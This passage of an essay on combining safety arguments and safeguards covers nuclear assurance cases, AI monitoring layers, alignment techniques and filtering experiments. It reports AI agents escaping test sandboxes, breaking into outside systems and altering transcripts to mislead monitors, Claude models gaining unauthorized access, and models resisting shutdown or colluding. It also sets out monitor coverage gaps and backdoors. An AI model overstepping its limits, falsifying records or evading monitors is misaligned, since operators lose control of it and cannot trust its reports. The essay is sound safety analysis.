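Test results add another kind of doubt, because a bad system can pass by luck. The table assumes a 10% chance of this even when the tests are realistic, and a 10% chance that the tests are unrealistic. It also follows Bloomfield and Littlewood in assuming that two valid sets of tests give no more confidence than one.

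| Arguments | Confidence from each alone | Both, with independent assumptions | Both, with the same assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proofs | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Two sets of tests | 81% | 89.1% | 81% |
| Tests and a proof | 81% and 90% | 98.1% | 90% |

Running more tests of the same kind reduces the chance of passing by luck, but it doesn't make the tests more realistic. If there is a 1% chance that the tests don't resemble real use, no number of successes will bring the doubt below 1% under these cautious rules, although a different kind of argument can.

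Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent. If engineers discover that their tests were unrealistic, they may conclude that they misunderstood the plant, and so doubt the specification as well. Engineers could choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but these would probably have to be weaker, so the engineers would need more evidence. Even good independent review has limits. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study that found physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century, even though scientists worldwide were checking one another's work.

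### How a second argument can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model that combines testing with verification, a mathematical check of the program. Testing can mislead if the checker that grades each test misses failures, and verification can mislead if the specification is wrong. These problems may occur together, because the same misunderstanding could affect both the checker and the specification.

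In one example that they consider reasonably plausible, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt that the program fails less than one time in a thousand, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a useful gain, but much less than an engineer would expect from multiplying the two doubts, which gives 1.4%. The example is also favorable, because the chance that the specification and the checker are both wrong is 10%. If they were independent, that chance would be 17.5%, and the same model would leave a doubt of about 7%.

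Another example gives a stranger result:

| Evidence | Confidence that the program fails less than 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 successful tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each argument raises confidence when used alone. But if the tests come first, successful verification makes the doubt almost 90 times as large.

To see why, imagine 100,000 systems that match the expert's beliefs. In 33 of them, the specification and the checker are both wrong. Those 33 pass all the tests because their checker never detects a failure. About 78,000 systems pass in total, so the 33 make up only 0.04% of the systems that remain at this stage.

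The expert also believes that only about 970 of the 100,000 programs are free of failures. Verification rejects almost any program that could ever fail, including tens of thousands that fail rarely enough to satisfy the claim. But in the model, any program passes verification against a wrong specification. About 880 systems therefore pass both checks, including the same 33 as before. Those 33 now make up 3.7% of the systems that pass, and most of the 33 are unreliable.

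The expert didn't expect the program to be perfect, so its passing verification was surprising. One explanation is that the program is perfect. Another is that the specification is wrong. If so, the checker is probably wrong too, which means the tests showed very little.

Favorable evidence can also lower confidence in a single argument. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, nearly 18,000 successful tests lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run without a failure makes the expert suspect that the checker is missing failures.

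Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in these examples look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. The assumption that a wrong specification lets every program through also exaggerates the effect. They found no case in which adding successful tests to successful verification lowered confidence, and they proved that this can't happen in their model if the claim is that the system will never fail.

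Even where the effect is real, leaving out the verification would be a mistake. The check does not make the system more dangerous, and the expert learns from it that the earlier evidence may be faulty. The expert should then examine the specification and the checker.

### Safety cases for AI systems

The same analysis applies to safety cases for AI systems. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it passed tests for dangerous behavior and because a monitor has found no such behavior in use. If the same language model grades the tests and acts as the monitor, both arguments depend on its ability to recognize dangerous behavior. If there is a 10% chance that it can't, the second argument doesn't reduce that doubt.

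A perfect test result can also be evidence that the grader is broken. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the grader misses everything, and that only 10% of models like this one would pass the tests with a working grader. If the model then passes every test, the chance that it behaves well rises from 10% to 69%, but the chance that the grader is broken also rises, from 5% to 34%. The developer therefore has less reason to trust every other model that the same grader has approved. Before relying on the result, the developer could give the grader examples of dangerous behavior and see whether it catches them.

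Recent general methods for judging safety arguments could help reviewers look for such problems. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses a case by asking whether its logic is sound, how probable its conclusion is, how well it stands up to objections and what risks remain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds a method for calculating confidence that uses the way a case divides its claims into smaller ones. For an AI system, the calculation would still depend on someone noticing that two of those smaller claims rely on the same grader.

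Using AI to help write the safety case can also introduce a shared weakness. ONR's draft principles ask owners to check any part of a nuclear safety case that AI has helped produce, and to tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. A reviewer could then find out whether the same AI system had worked on both lines of argument and might have made the same mistake in each.

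## Combined safeguards at AI companies: shared weaknesses and measured gains

Sizewell B's owner had to give regulators a failure rate for each of the reactor's two protection systems and defend both figures. AI companies also combine safeguards and call this defense in depth, but their techniques are much newer. According to the *Technical primer* (2026), a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

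### What the companies say about their layers

Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defense in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on technical safety also appealed to the idea, but specifically for misuse, when people use AI to do harm. A safeguard against misuse may not help against an AI agent that does harm on its own. For example, a filter that blocks questions about weapons would not stop an agent from breaking into a computer while doing an innocent task.

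The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) illustrates this with a Swiss cheese diagram. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists some typical layers from the 2026 report. Developers may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and mark its output so that people can trace it after an incident.

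The refusal training and the filters can back each other up against a harmful request. The marks can't stop one, but they help people respond afterward. If developers release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, they lose several layers at once because they no longer control the filters or see how people use the model. In its summary of the 2026 report, the policy institute IISD says that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

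Anthropic is more specific about one of its layers, a set of classifiers that guard against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in these classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people who report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October with an automated system. Such tests show how well the classifiers resist attack, but to learn how much they add to refusal training, Anthropic would also have to compare the same model with and without them.

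OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for monitoring the company's own AI agents: probes that inspect a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows. The probes check every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and pass concerning signals on for closer investigation.

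The protection four layers give depends on which activity each one examines. Suppose each catches 90% of the harmful activity it examines, independently of the others. If all four examine everything and any of them can raise the alarm, they miss 0.01% of harmful activity. If each later layer examines only what the one before it flagged, all four must catch harmful activity to stop it, and they miss about 34%.

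The second arrangement can still be sensible because it reduces false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags one harmless action in ten, a million harmless actions produce about 100 alarms when all four layers have to agree, but about 344,000 when any one layer can raise the alarm, far more than people could investigate. Requiring agreement lets any one layer prevent a false alarm, but it also means that real harm goes undetected if any one layer misses it. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which could reveal harmful activity that the earlier layers missed.

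The layers also share a weakness if some activity never reaches them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found vulnerabilities and gaps in coverage in the system as it stood in July. If a monitoring system covers 95% of agents' activity and harm is spread evenly across all of that activity, it misses at least 5% of the harm however many layers it has.

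Rein works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and had already spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. METR (2026) reports that this test also found several vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers could judge this because Anthropic had written down its claims. They could not have worked out which faults mattered from a list of layers alone.

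### When a layer is missing

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time.

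Henry is right that the incident doesn't show that monitoring fails, but OpenAI's claim is only moderate evidence that it works. OpenAI tests its monitors on records of past incidents to see whether they raise the alarm. However, agents that knew about the monitor might have behaved differently.

An altered transcript can mislead two monitors that both read it, even if different companies built them. A monitor that inspects a model's internal activity doesn't depend on the transcript in this way. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

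Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave the models internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Its safeguards were also off, but the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

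Evaluators had good reason to remove layers in these tests, since they can't measure what a model is able to do if a safeguard stops it. But with the cybersecurity safeguards off, protection depended more on isolation, which also failed in the three cases that Anthropic reported. The models' training then failed to prevent the harm. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behavior: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It helps to separate these causes, because repairing the test environment would not make the models any less willing to do harm.

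### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Alignment techniques, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, can also fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven of them to see which conditions might defeat several at once. They looked for general conditions that could affect many kinds of technique, rather than problems peculiar to one. They chose these seven:

- **Cost:** Developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax" that a technique imposes, such as lower performance.
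- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** Models start pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
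- **Evaluation:** Judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** Models that behave well in training do something dangerous in new situations.

Three of the techniques train a model on judgments of its work. In human feedback, people judge the model's answers. In AI feedback, another model judges them against written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform it.

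The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then change them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve. Developers then train a stronger system on the results and repeat the process.

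In the table, a cross means that Dung and Mai judged a technique vulnerable to a condition, a dash means they judged it safe from that condition, and a question mark means they weren't sure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
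| Weak-to-strong training | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail under the same six conditions, so combining them adds no protection against any of them. Human feedback fails under five of those conditions, and a developer who adds the other two techniques to it is still exposed to all five. These three techniques are the easiest to combine because they fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they also overlap the most.

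Dangerous generalization is the only weakness that debate and representation engineering clearly share. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Representation engineering and Scientist AI look like an even better pair, because they share no weakness in the table even if every uncertain entry turns out to be a weakness. But Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, and nobody knows whether it can be combined with current training methods.

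Dung and Mai suggest that developers keep some techniques in reserve, such as Thornley's method of training agents not to resist shutdown, in case resistance becomes a serious problem. A reserve technique adds no protection until someone notices the problem and switches to that technique. Switching could take months if it requires training a new model.

### Where the table and text disagree

Dung and Mai's written analysis doesn't always match their table. The largest difference is over iterated amplification, which they mark in the table as safe from deception and collusion. In the text, they explain that it may be prone to both, because the AI systems working on different parts of a task could become highly capable. They later name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the threat of deception, so the text probably reflects their view better.

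With those corrections, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two, and it would share three of them with AI feedback instead of one. This undermines the claim that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest weaknesses. Representation engineering would have fewer than iterated amplification, and the two are tied even in the uncorrected table.

In the table, Scientist AI has a question mark under capability, although the text concludes that capability is a weakness. One passage in the discussion also implies that representation engineering is safe from dangerous generalization, which contradicts the table and the detailed analysis. If that passage were right, debate and representation engineering would share no weakness. The version published in July 2026 still contains all these discrepancies. None of them affects the overlap between human feedback, AI feedback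 and weak-to-strong training.

### What the crosses leave out

A cross in the table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition. Two techniques that each fail 5% of the time under a shared condition would get the same crosses as two that each fail 90% of the time. If their failures are otherwise independent, the first pair would fail together 0.25% of the time under that condition and the second pair 81%.

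The conditions may also occur together. A sudden jump in capability could defeat debate, because the human judge could no longer follow the arguments. If the same jump made models deceptive early in training, it could defeat representation engineering too. Both techniques would then fail, even though debate has a cross only under capability and representation engineering has one only under deception. A system capable enough to search for weaknesses in one technique may also search for them in all the others.

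Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and their list of conditions as incomplete. They also leave out monitoring and other controls meant to limit harm from an imperfectly aligned model. Their table is therefore most useful for choosing which combinations to test. Two techniques with identical rows are a poor choice as independent backups unless an experiment shows that they fail on different occasions, and even techniques with different rows need a test to show that they work together.

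Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a hidden "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behavior and training against difficult prompts could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. This supports the warning that several kinds of training may share a weakness, though the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

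### Filtering and circuit breaking, alone and together

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two safeguards separately and together. The researchers wanted to release models whose weights anyone could download without spreading knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. Once a model is public, its developers can't withdraw every copy, so the protection has to be part of the model.

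The first safeguard filtered the training data. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

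The second safeguard, circuit breaking, comes after the main training. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material while leaving its other processing alone. This is meant to stop the model from using dangerous knowledge that filtering is meant to keep it from learning.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They measured dangerous knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

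Both safeguards greatly reduced what the models could answer, and neither harmed their general abilities much. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the other version, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. On these tests, either safeguard could have served as a backup for the other.

Filtering and circuit breaking performed differently in other tests. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the dangerous subject, more than ten times as many as models with existing safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking weakened quickly when the researchers trained the models further, even on harmless text. But circuit breaking, unlike filtering, stopped models from using dangerous information included with a question.

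So a model with both safeguards has two layers of protection against an ordinary question, but mainly one against each of these other problems. The combination still covered more than either safeguard alone, with more resistance in two further kinds of test and about the same in the rest. No safeguard, alone or combined, withstood the hardest test.

A model trained on filtered data can still use sensitive information that someone gives it, and this limitation of filtering could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology, so the model would have that knowledge only when the company supplied it. The limitation would be a weakness in a model with public weights, because the developer can't control what people give it.

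The experiment also shows why a table based on expert judgment needs testing. Dung and Mai treat circuit breaking as a form of representation engineering, which has only two crosses in their table. Neither cross is for protection that wears off when people adapt a model for harmless purposes, because none of their seven conditions describes that problem.

### A third safeguard without a clear gain

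O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information. They reasoned that if keeping facts out of the training data helped, adding incorrect versions might help more. They had a language model rewrite biology texts in two ways, one with errors meant to escape a nonexpert's notice and one with drastic changes. They mixed these texts into the last stage of training.

The false texts seemed to slow the models' learning slightly when the researchers later trained them on the real material. But overall, there was no convincing evidence that adding the texts worked better than filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test.

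O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false texts got the models used to biological language, which helped them guess answers, but did not give them consistent false beliefs. If so, part of the increase came from better guessing rather than real knowledge. The result is specific to this way of writing the texts, and Anthropic researchers had earlier reported success with a small trial of the same idea.

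Without the comparison, a developer could have described the model as having a third layer of protection. The idea is plausible and relies on a different mechanism from filtering. These are the usual reasons to expect a safeguard to add protection.

The three safeguards had to reduce fairly small models' knowledge of one subject, which is easier to measure than deception. The results therefore can't provide a failure rate for the combinations in Dung and Mai's table. However, they show that researchers can test a combination of two safeguards by training the same model with each one alone, with both, and with neither.

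### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A more recent experiment tested how much adding one tool helps an investigation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool from two language models. One turns a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

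The researchers then asked AI agents to investigate a model deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that the tool helps with investigations, but the experiment didn't measure how much the tool would add to safeguards already in use.

The tool may also share weaknesses with the model it examines, because both of its parts start as copies of that model. Training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description could sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which helps guard against both problems.

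Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in working monitors. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned toward safety work that can help within 18 months, partly because monitors that read only a model's answers and written reasoning may become less effective (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

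Lindsey also states that the new monitors, which are meant to catch misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words, aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An argument that a model is safe therefore shouldn't depend on them alone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was similarly frank in December 2025, writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of large models working as agents on long tasks.

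A secondary monitor can be useful without being able to replace the primary one. Suppose one monitor reads written reasoning and catches 95% of incidents, and a second reads internal activity and catches half of those the first misses. Together they miss 2.5%. If models start to write down less of their reasoning and the first monitor catches only 60%, the pair misses 20%, eight times as many, even though the second monitor still catches half of what the first misses.
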